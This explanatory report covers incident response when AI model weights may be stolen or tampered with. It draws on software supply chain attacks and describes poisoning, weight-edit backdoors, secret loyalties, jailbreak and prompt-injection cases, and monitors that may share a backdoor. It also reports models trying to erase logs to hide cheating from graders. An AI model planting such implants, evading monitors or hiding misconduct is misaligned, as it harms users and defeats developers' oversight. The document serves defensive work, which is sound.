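# Incident response when trained model weights may be compromised

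## What compromised weights are and what a response involves

The weights of an AI model are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Weights are compromised when someone has stolen them or changed them without authorization. Incident response is the work that follows when someone discovers or suspects a compromise. When a developer suspects a change, it has to contain the model, test it, trace the cause, warn other people, take bad copies out of service, and repair or replace the weights. Most of the methods come from software security, and some work poorly when applied to model weights.

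### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce output. An attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, and ordinary malware scanners look for such code. They can't detect a harmful behavior that the model has learned, because that behavior is stored in the weights and involves no malicious code.

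Developers produce weights in stages. In pre-training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using smaller datasets and feedback on the model's answers. Developers and customers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. An old checkpoint can be useful after an incident because it may predate the tampering.

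Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file that holds only a correction to the original weights. For example, a table of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter stores two smaller tables, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model runs on $W + BA$. Together, $B$ and $A$ hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. People share adapters freely, and a bad adapter can compromise a model even if the original weights are intact.

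The response depends heavily on where the weights are. Users reach a hosted model through servers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can switch it off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and can also make descendants of it, which are models produced from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on its outputs.

### Theft and tampering

Security specialists classify harms to information by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has altered anything without authorization) and availability (the system runs when people need it). Stealing weights is a breach of confidentiality. The thief can run or alter the copy, but the developer's own model behaves as before. Tampering with weights is a breach of integrity, and it means the developer can no longer rely on its own model. Both can happen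 at once, because an intruder who can read a file can sometimes write to it too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but that there is no equivalent for integrity.

The concern after tampering is implanted behavior, meaning behavior that someone deliberately put into the model without authorization. There are three main ways to implant it.

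One way to compromise weights is poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data. Poisoning the pre-training data requires no inside access, because developers collect so much of it from the open web, but the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider's access to reach it, and the same access may let the attacker study the filters. Reading through the data afterwards may not show whether it was poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge that had been told exactly how the poisoning worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

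Another route is an unauthorized change to the training process or directly to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne gave direct edits a low priority because they expected them to be easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints. Newer work weakens that argument. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that makes an agent execute an attacker's command when a specific signal appears. It needs only small changes to the weights and no retraining. The underlying paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), reports that the edited models keep their normal behavior. If so, a check for sudden loss of quality would probably miss the edit, although comparing the file with a trusted copy would still reveal a change.

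In the last route, the attacker trains a malicious model elsewhere and replaces the good one with it, which bypasses every defense of the training data. On a public download site, the attacker may only need to upload a look-alike. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model altered to produce falsehoods appeared on a public site looking just like the real one. Adapters carry the same risk, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a way to screen them before use.

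### How little poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the cases it tested, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. People used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, and that large models were therefore safe in practice, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

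The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They trained 72 models in all, counting variations in the amount of clean text and three runs of each setup. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

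This makes filters a less reliable defense. Banerjee and Aarne give an example in which 287,000 poisoned tokens must get past a filter that catches 99.9% of them. The attacker must then plant 287,000 / (1 − 0.999), or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. The example assumes that the 250-document figure holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, so it is only an illustration.

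Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behavior an attacker could implant. Souly and colleagues got similar results for switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, for complying with harmful requests. But they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, and they say they have not shown a complete attack. The number of examples needed to teach something subtle, such as writing insecure code for one particular victim, is still unknown.

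### From sabotage to secret loyalty

An attacker might implant a wide range of behaviors in a model. Banerjee and Aarne place sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, at one end of this range. Benchmarks tend to reveal it. Next is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions about politics, because the slant is not concealed.

A harder case is a backdoor, which is implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The attacker has to trade potential damage against the risk of detection, as Banerjee discusses in a separate essay. A backdoor that activates in every American codebase could do vast damage, but someone would quite plausibly notice it in testing before release. One that activates only on an obscure variable name is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains that name.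 The narrow kind is therefore most useful to an attacker who can already place the trigger where they want it.

The most extreme case is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition deliberately instilled in a model to advance a particular actor's interests. In the version that worries Banerjee and Aarne most, the model needs no trigger and works out how to serve that actor in each new situation. They judged that models at the time of writing were not yet capable of this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train narrower versions into open-weight models in ways that auditors miss if they see only inputs and outputs.

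### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, given their money, skill and record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rank insiders second and pay special attention to executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups might attempt a crude attack using public data. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with misaligned goals that tamper with the training of their successors. They doubted that the models of the time could do this, but agents have since shown at least the technical skill. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that agents planted the backdoors when researchers asked them to.

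They leave criminals off the list, arguing that ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. That reasoning looks weaker now that companies let AI agents run commands on their machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A criminal who could do that would have a new way to deploy ransomware and steal data, so a responder should not rule criminals out.

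### Known cases

There is little public evidence of real attacks. The most cited case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it by placing text in public code repositories. The claim goes back to *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), in which Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator found that a prompt mentioning Pliny got R1 to drop its restrictions without any internet connection. They concluded that the model had trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That may well be right, but they inferred it from the model's behavior, without training records to confirm it. Publishing jailbreaks also differs from trying to plant a backdoor.

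A similar feat with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max probably did not involve the weights. Pliny said it worked through the model's search tool, and a researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* called it indirect prompt injection, in which the model picks up hostile instructions from text it retrieves while running. Responders need to distinguish prompt injection from compromised weights early, because replacing the weights would not remove a poisoned web page.

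Banerjee thinks the evidence is somewhat better for Grok 4, xAI's model, where a short command containing Pliny's name removed the safeguards, probably because xAI trained on posts from X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence of a deliberate attack. The Pravda network is a group of some 150 Russian websites that publish articles suited to AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that its content has reached training data and changed how models behave.

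Researchers made the other examples on record, PoisonGPT, Lazarus and the 72 poisoned models, to show that such things are possible. There is no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately implanting behavior in a leading developer's model and then using it. That is mildly reassuring at best, because victims dislike publicity and a successful operation may never come to light, as Banerjee remarks about sabotage in general.

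### The standard response cycle

Response plans usually start from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version and replaced one from 2012. The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a time when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version spreads the work over six functions and recommends that organizations share lessons as they learn them. The right-hand column of the table below applies these functions to weights.

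| Function | Meaning in the NIST guidance | Applied to suspect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, expectations and policy | Decide in advance who may take a model offline |
| Identify | Understand current risks; improve | Keep a list of checkpoints, copies and known descendants |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Sign checkpoints and limit who can change weights or data |
| Detect | Find and analyze possible attacks | Check files, scan the weights, test the model |
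| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Contain the model, trace the cause, tell others, revoke and recall copies |
| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Repair or replace the weights and resume service |

Quarantine means taking weights out of use and restricting access to them while keeping them as evidence. Revocation means publishing a machine-readable statement that a key, signature or file should no longer be trusted. Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model, while recall means getting copies already supplied taken out of service. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model in minutes, but thousands of copies may still be running elsewhere. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and making it public on an agreed schedule.

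Nelson and colleagues define an incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" integrity, confidentiality or availability without lawful authority, and they note that telling whether a suspicious event qualifies often takes further analysis. When the event involves model weights, that analysis may never be conclusive, and the developer then has to make expensive decisions, such as shutting down a product, based on a suspicion. Under the guidance, leadership has a say in decisions of that size, and lawyers, press officers and, where an employee is the suspect, human resources are also involved.

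### Four differences from software

Weights have no readable source code. A programmer who suspects software has been tampered with can compare it with the previous version and read the lines that changed. The same comparison is hard to interpret for weights, because even legitimate training may change nearly every number between checkpoints, and no single number means anything by itself.

Repairing a model is also harder than patching software, where a vendor can often correct a few lines and leave the rest alone. A model's developer has to train it further or edit its weights, which may disturb other abilities or fail to remove the implant. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone, the backdoor weakened only slowly. A developer can replace a hosted model on its own servers, but *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, points out that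 nobody can patch open-weight checkpoints after release.

Tests may never elicit a backdoor's behavior. A backdoored model acts normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft notes, and the tester does not know the trigger. Malicious software can lie dormant too, but an analyst can at least find the branch in the code and read what activates it. A clean test result for a model provides some evidence about the inputs tested but little about others.

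Finally, models derived from a compromised model can inherit its fault. Programs built on flawed software can inherit flaws too, but they usually come with some list of their components, whereas a derived model may have a new name, altered weights and no record of the model it came from.

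## Four software supply chain attacks and how they were cleaned up

In a software supply chain attack, someone tampers with a product before it reaches its users, who then install the malicious code as part of a program they trust. A model released with implanted behavior would reach people in the same way. No leading AI developer has publicly cleaned up after such a release, so the closest evidence about cleanup comes from software. In four attacks between 2020 and 2025, the attackers each got in by a different route and left responders with different problems.

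### SolarWinds: malicious updates with valid signatures

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, including those of many US federal agencies. Attackers were inside its systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. SolarWinds found that they had planted a program on its build system, which turns source code into the finished product. During each build, the program inserted SUNBURST, a software backdoor, or hidden way into a computer. The attackers left the source code itself unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the backdoor.

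SolarWinds then signed the finished updates as usual. The signatures on the malicious updates were valid because a digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key, and these files did come from SolarWinds.

The attackers did a trial run in SolarWinds' October 2019 Orion release, which contained test changes but no backdoor. The next four updates contained neither. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first insertion of the backdoor to February 20, 2020. SolarWinds released malicious versions between March and June, and the attackers then removed their code from the build system. Nobody recognized the backdoor until December, about nine months after the first malicious release, although two customers had reported suspicious activity before then. SolarWinds investigated the first report with the customer and two security companies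 but didn't find the cause.

The discovery began at FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), given to Congress, describes how staff followed up an alert in late November 2020 that an employee had registered a second phone for login codes. The employee said the phone wasn't theirs. FireEye announced on December 8 that intruders had broken in, but it didn't yet know how. The earliest trace led to a SolarWinds server where investigators could find nothing malicious. FireEye told GBH (2020) that its analysts then decompiled more than 4,000 executable files, translating machine code back into a form people can read. They found the implant in the resulting millions of lines.

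FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and disclosed the attack publicly the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which included technical signs that other organizations could search for. SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its traffic as Orion's own, which made it hard for victims to detect on their own. Mandia testified that most victims learned of it only when law enforcement or a business partner told them.

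Also on December 13, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency order to federal agencies, *ED 21-01*. Agencies with the necessary skills first had to copy the memory or disks of affected machines. All agencies then had to disconnect Orion or power it down, and report by noon the next day. They also had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those machines and reset every password or key that Orion had used or stored. They could not install a patched version until CISA gave further guidance. FireEye gave private companies similar advice, because upgrading an affected machine could overwrite evidence and leave other backdoors in place.

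The first order covered every version in a wide range. On December 18, CISA narrowed it to the versions known to contain the backdoor, and its January guidance lists five, each with an exact file version. Some releases in the original range turned out to be clean, but including them was less harmful than missing a backdoored one would have been. Agencies also had to label and isolate backups of the bad versions so nobody would restore them by accident.

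Even then, CISA did not call Orion safe. The National Security Agency had examined a later release and verified that the malicious code was gone. But the attackers had long had access to the source code, and CISA thought they were well placed to find ordinary flaws that would remain after the cleanup.

The attackers exploited far fewer organizations than received the backdoor. The news site Security Affairs reported that SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers. Up to 18,000 had downloaded a compromised version, but by May 2021 the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 through it. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers with no internet access. For the remaining customers, the company based its estimate on records of DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a server's address, because SUNBURST had to contact its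 controllers before they could use it. CyberScoop puts the count for the whole campaign slightly higher, at nine US agencies and roughly 100 companies.

FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also used a feature in SUNBURST to shut it down. This kill switch did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. CISA gave agencies with evidence of such intruders until July 16, 2021, seven months after the first order, to remove them.

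SolarWinds never established how the attackers first got in, but narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. It also reported that the attackers had removed evidence. In January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest known suspicious activity to September 2019. By May, it had found signs of intrusion at least nine months before the October 2019 test, so a "safe" date chosen from the first timeline would have been too late by most of a year.

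### 3CX: a breach inherited from another company

3CX, which makes software for voice and video calls, claimed more than 600,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2023). On March 29, 2023, it emerged that its Windows and macOS desktop apps contained malicious code that stole data (The Hacker News, 2023). The security firm Todyl says it had detected the bad update a week earlier. Computer Weekly's *3CX incident may be world's first double supply chain attack* identifies one bad version as 18.12.416. 3CX told customers to uninstall the desktop app and use the browser version instead.

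The first explanation of the 3CX attack was wrong. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant*, 3CX's chief executive blamed an infected "upstream library", a component written by someone else. People suspected FFmpeg, a popular video and audio project, because the malicious file was called ffmpeg.dll. FFmpeg's developers replied that they distribute only source code, so they couldn't have supplied an infected compiled file.

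3CX hired Mandiant, a Google-owned incident response firm, which traced the breach to 2022, when a 3CX employee installed X_Trader, a discontinued trading program from Trading Technologies. The installer contained malware. The attackers used that foothold to reach the systems on which 3CX built its Windows and macOS apps, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*. Mandiant called this the first case it knew of in which one supply chain attack had led to another. The attackers had been inside 3CX for at least about three months, and possibly for more than a year. 3CX confirmed in April 2023 that they belonged to a North Korean state-backed group, according to Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023).

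Trading Technologies was the last party to hear. Mandiant informed it on April 11, almost two weeks after the 3CX news broke, and published its findings around April 20. In Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, a spokesperson says the company had not had time to verify Mandiant's findings and objects to the phrase "supply chain attack", because Trading Technologies had never supplied 3CX with anything and had no relationship with it.

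That objection is about reputation, but it also matters in practice, because even a complete list of 3CX's suppliers and its product's components would not have included X_Trader. To find it, an investigator had to look at what one employee had installed on a computer.

The extent of the damage remained unclear. Mandiant expected many more victims among the customers of both companies, but nobody knew whether anyone outside 3CX had downloaded the infected X_Trader. As with SolarWinds, the attackers were selective. MITRE notes that only some 3CX systems were affected and that later targeting focused on the defense and cryptocurrency sectors.

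### xz Utils: half a second, and a contributor nobody could trust

xz Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In early 2024 someone used the account of a trusted contributor to put a backdoor in it. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two bad releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to late February and March 9. The attacker hid most of the code in the public repository, disguised as test files. The line that activated it appeared only in the packaged download, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed much.

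The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor after about a month. He had noticed that remote logins on test versions of Debian Linux were using a surprising amount of processing power, and that a debugging tool was reporting errors. He reported the cause on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the backdoor searched through the login program's memory before changing anything. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, recorded which instructions the processor ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two runs diverged.

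The backdoor was designed to hinder that kind of work. It stayed inactive in some debugging environments, and at first Freund could not reproduce the delay when he started the login program by hand. The attacker had also seen the debugging errors and changed the code in version 5.6.1 to remove them. If the backdoor had been slightly faster, it might have been discovered much later.

Freund first suspected that only Debian's copy of xz was compromised, so he wrote to Debian's security team. When he realized that the problem was in xz itself, he reported it to a private list for Linux distributions rather than to the xz project, because someone on the project appeared to be responsible. One of the distributions informed CISA. Freund later confirmed that private feedback had improved his report before he published it.

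Identifying the bad versions was easy, and few stable systems had installed them. Users had to return to code from before 5.6.0, and another engineer had written a script to check whether a system was likely to be vulnerable. But 5.5 might be no safer if the same person had worked on it. Gaynor (2024), replying to Freund on the mailing list, asked whether going back before 5.6.0 was enough. Liguori (2024) answered that he would not trust even the older downloads on the project's site, since the malicious person clearly had the signing key and could have replaced them. Delalande (2024) pointed to recent patches to Linux itself involving the same contributor and hoped they would get extra scrutiny.

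These replies imply three cutoffs for what to distrust: two releases, everything on one website, or everything one person had worked on. Freund had technical evidence only for the first, and the wider two depended on a judgment about the contributor. Freund thought direct involvement more likely than a stolen account, because the contributor had discussed the supposed fixes with other people. Distrusting more is safer in one respect, but it also discards more honest bug fixes and makes more work for volunteers.

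The next day GitHub, which hosted the project, disabled the repository. This blocked the dangerous file but also broke the links in Freund's report to the malicious changes, so Patrakov (2024) had to repost them using a surviving copy elsewhere. A smaller lesson is that responders need to keep a dangerous file available to investigators as well as block it.

### Shai-Hulud: stolen credentials that spread by themselves

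npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which are reusable pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. On September 15, 2025, the security company Socket disclosed that a self-replicating program was spreading through it. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) considers it likely that the attack began with a campaign to steal credentials. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) identifies the first compromised package as @ctrl/tinycolor.

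The worm ran automatically when a programmer installed an infected package. It searched the computer for passwords and access keys, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public repository named Shai-Hulud. If it found a credential for publishing on npm, it used it to insert itself into the programmer's other packages and publish new versions. These came from the programmer's own account, so users had no obvious reason to doubt them.

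The worm was easy to notice because it posted stolen passwords in public under its own name, and it had probably been running for days at most before Socket described it. The difficulty was the number of packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500 on September 23, while the Singapore agency reported more than 180 on the same day, possibly from an older list. Researchers identified bad releases package by package, and Socket kept a running list.

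Here the public warning came before the formal notice. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, formally notified GitHub, which runs npm, only on September 24, when GitHub was already responding. Waiting for a private fix would have made little sense while the worm was publishing new copies of itself.

CISA told organizations to search their software for affected packages, including those installed as dependencies of other packages, and to check their own servers for saved copies. It also told them to protect accounts with phishing-resistant login methods and to replace all developer credentials immediately, because the attacker could still use stolen credentials after the packages were removed.

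CISA also advised reverting to known safe releases from before September 16. Socket had already disclosed the attack on September 15, so some malicious releases were older than CISA's date, and responders couldn't use the date to identify safe releases without the list of malicious ones. GitHub said on October 23 that it had resolved the incident and added new controls. Fortinet dates the first reports of a second wave, "Shai-Hulud 2.0", to November 24.

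### The four attacks compared

| | SolarWinds | 3CX | xz Utils | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Program planted on the build system | Infected product from another company, then the build systems | Account of a trusted contributor | Stolen publishing credentials |
| Time unnoticed | About nine months from the first bad release | At least three months from the first intrusion | About a month | Probably days |
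| What exposed it | Strange phone registration at a customer | Detection by security firms | Half-second delay at login | Researchers spotted infected packages |
| Bad versions | Five listed versions | Numbered releases, including 18.12.416 | 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Growing list of packages |
| Reach | Up to 18,000 downloads, roughly 100 organizations exploited | Some systems among 600,000 customers | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux | More than 500 packages |
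| Who learned when | SolarWinds, then the public a day later | Customers, then Trading Technologies | Debian, other distributions, then the public | The public at once |
| Instructions to users | Disconnect, rebuild, reset credentials | Uninstall the desktop app | Go back to code from before 5.6.0 | Replace packages and credentials |
| Left uncertain | How the attackers first got in | Other victims of X_Trader | How far back to distrust the contributor | Full extent, and whether it would return |

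### Steps that carry over to weights

Much of the responders' work in the first days had little to do with code. They copied the evidence before repairing anything, and a developer can do the same with a suspect checkpoint and the logs of the training run that produced it. CISA's rule about isolating bad backups also applies, because developers keep many checkpoints and an engineer unaware of the incident could easily start the next model from a bad one.

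Starting with a wide range of suspect versions and narrowing it later makes sense for weights too. The developer would stop using every checkpoint saved after the earliest plausible date of tampering, and resume using each one only when there is evidence that it is safe. Narrowing the range will take longer than it did for Orion, where analysts could check each version for a known piece of code.

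CISA told agencies to distrust both Orion and every machine it monitored. What to distrust after a model is compromised depends on what the model was used for. If it was a coding agent, the software it wrote and any password it could read are suspect. Replacing the model fixes neither problem, just as removing an npm package still left the attacker with the stolen credentials.

Freund bypassed the people he suspected when he reported the problem, and a company's employees need a way to do the same if they suspect a colleague of poisoning a model. The 3CX case shows why the search also has to include things nobody would list as a supplier, such as a dataset or adapter that one researcher downloaded for an experiment.

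The Shai-Hulud method would work almost unchanged against model weights. Someone with a stolen credential for a developer's account on a model-sharing site could upload an altered model under the developer's name. As with Shai-Hulud, responders would first cancel the credential and check everything the account has published.

### Steps that relied on things weights lack

FireEye and Freund both started with a vague suspicion and proved it by reading code and finding the malicious instructions. The National Security Agency could later confirm that a new version no longer contained those instructions. Nobody can clear a retrained model in the same way, because there is no code to read.

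The xz backdoor ran extra instructions, and the resulting delay led to its discovery. A backdoor in a language model's weights would cause no such delay, because the model does essentially the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not a trigger is present.

SUNBURST also had to contact a server, which let SolarWinds estimate the number of victims from DNS records and let FireEye and its partners use a kill switch. A backdoor in weights needs no outside contact, since the trigger arrives in the ordinary input. The developer of a hosted model may be able to search stored conversations for the trigger once it knows the trigger. If an open-weight model runs on other people's computers, the developer has no records to search and probably cannot find out whether one user in 180 was attacked or all of them.

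Exact version numbers made these cleanups much easier. An administrator could look up "5.6.1" and know in seconds whether a system was affected. Exact copies of a weights file are also easy to recognize, because they share a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But even light fine-tuning or compression changes the hash, and the result may still contain the implant. The npm cleanup was hard even with files that listed every package a program used, including the indirect ones, and many descendants of a model have no comparable record.

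The biggest difference between recovering from a software attack and recovering from a model compromise is how quickly a clean version can be built. The attackers had not altered Orion's source code, and they had stopped inserting SUNBURST in June 2020, so a version without it was already available when the attack became public. In general, a software company with clean source code can produce a clean program in hours or days if its build tools, including the compiler, are sound. Rebuilding a large model means training it again, which can take months, and if the training data is poisoned, the new model will be too.

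SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way. Comparing results would be of little use for a large model, even if a developer could afford to train it three times, because small differences in the order of calculations usually make the final weights differ between runs that nobody has tampered with.

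An older checkpoint is the closest substitute for a quick clean build, but the developer has to know when the tampering began to choose one. That date can change as evidence emerges. During the SolarWinds investigation, the company's estimate of when the intruders arrived moved at least eight months earlier. Recovery is much easier if the attacker only swapped the finished file or added a bad adapter, because the developer can restore the original file or remove the adapter about as quickly as a Linux user could go back to an older version of xz.

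## Containment, evidence and file checks in the first days

A developer's first evidence of a compromise will rarely concern the weights themselves. It may be as indirect as the strange phone registration that led FireEye to discover the SolarWinds attack.

### What raises suspicion

| Warning sign | What it puts in doubt | Useful first check |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion into systems that store or train models | Every file the intruder could write to | Compare weights and data with hashes recorded before the intrusion |
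| A weights file that doesn't match its recorded hash | That file and any model made from it | Rule out a failed copy or a change of format, then find out who last wrote it |
| An insider case, such as an employee caught bypassing access controls | Data, code and checkpoints that person could change | Have someone from another team pull the access logs |
| A breach at a data supplier | Deliveries since the breach began | Match the supplier's dates to training runs |
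| A report from a customer or researcher | The version they used | Repeat the test with web search and other tools switched off |
| Odd behavior | Possibly the weights, but also the prompt, retrieved text or serving software | Run the same input on a separate, verified copy |

None of these signs shows that anyone implanted a behavior. Odd behavior is probably the weakest sign, because ordinary training often causes it and a well-made backdoor doesn't affect behavior until someone uses the trigger. An intruder with write access to the weights is a much better reason to act, even if the model seems to behave normally.

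Signs of a compromise also tend to reach different people. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts the NIST guidance to AI systems, classifies poisoning as a data incident and a backdoor as a model incident, with a separate category for infrastructure. One attack on a model's weights could produce alerts in all three categories, so a developer needs someone to review them together in one place.

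### The first steps

The developer starts by freezing training and releases. The freeze should cover runs that start from the suspect weights and runs that learn from the suspect model's outputs, because both produce models derived from the suspect one. It should also cover automatic deletion, since training systems often discard old checkpoints and logs to save space, and the next checkpoint deleted may be the last from before the tampering. It is better to save a run's full state before stopping it, because the current weights and the optimizer state (running statistics that shape the next update) are in the machines' memory and disappear when the machines shut down.

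Next, responders preserve the evidence. They copy the checkpoints, the training data and the order in which the run used it, the training code, and the logs showing who accessed what. They record a hash of each copy as they make it, so they can later show that nobody has changed it. They should keep the copies in storage that can't be overwritten, under the control of someone outside the team that trained the model. If an agent is still doing damage, responders should stop it before they try to collect better logs.

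Responders then cut off the model's access to tools and code, because a suspect model may be working inside the company as a coding agent with permission to edit the training code or even the monitoring system. They should do this before they rotate credentials (replace passwords, keys and access tokens), because a model that still has access might read the new ones. They should rotate every credential the model or an intruder could have read, and those for the accounts and keys that allow someone to change or sign weights. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends a broad precautionary change of credentials after any suspected breach.

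The developer then quarantines the weights by moving them to encrypted storage that only a few people can open and removing the copies from servers, researchers' folders and partners' systems. Investigators keep one working copy on an isolated machine for testing. These steps require knowing where the copies are, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI tells organizations to keep inventories of their datasets and model files.

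The same framework suggests containing an incident by switching to a safe snapshot of the model, limiting the rate of requests and revoking leaked keys. The first two work less well against implanted behavior, because in the first days nobody may know which snapshots are safe, and limiting requests does little about a backdoor that a single message can activate.

Before an incident, the developer should name the person who will make these decisions. The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. The commander consults the lawyers before engineers shut the model down. Suspending a model that the public relies on is a harder decision than pausing an internal one, but both need someone with clear authority to decide.

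The framework's sample chart makes the AI engineers both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation, and the commander is only consulted. This needs changing for a weights incident, because if one of those engineers may have poisoned the model, somebody from outside the team has to be in charge. The framework tells organizations to adapt the chart.

### Who should investigate

Developers increasingly use AI models to search logs for misbehavior, and investigators facing thousands of events would struggle without them. But the suspect model shouldn't do this work. If it has a secret loyalty, it might misreport what it finds or use its access to alter the evidence.

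A monitor is a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags trouble. Developers often build it from the same base model or data as the model it checks, so it may be compromised too. If the poison was in shared pre-training data, the monitor also learned from it. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor at several model sizes, which makes it more plausible that a smaller monitor picked up the same backdoor as the large model. A monitor trained on the suspect model's outputs is one of its descendants. An insider who could change the model may also have been able to change the monitor.

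Models can interfere with records even when nobody has implanted anything in them. OpenAI found that models in its July 2026 incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors. A developer should keep its logs on a system the model can't write to.

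During the same incident, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had to find an outside model quickly. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack logs inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

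When the weights are suspect, vetting an outside model should include checking its base model and training data, because a model that shares a base model or much of its training data with the suspect model isn't independent. The outside model might also have a backdoor of its own. It would be sensible to have two unrelated models read the same logs and have people check a sample by hand.

### Checking the files

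The quickest technical test is to compare hashes to check whether the weights on a server are the ones the developer meant to put there. Large models come in several files, called shards, each with its own hash. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, and guessing would take around $2^{256}$ attempts.

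The developer hashes every shard and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, producing a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. Without a signature, an attacker who can change the weights may be able to change the manifest to match.

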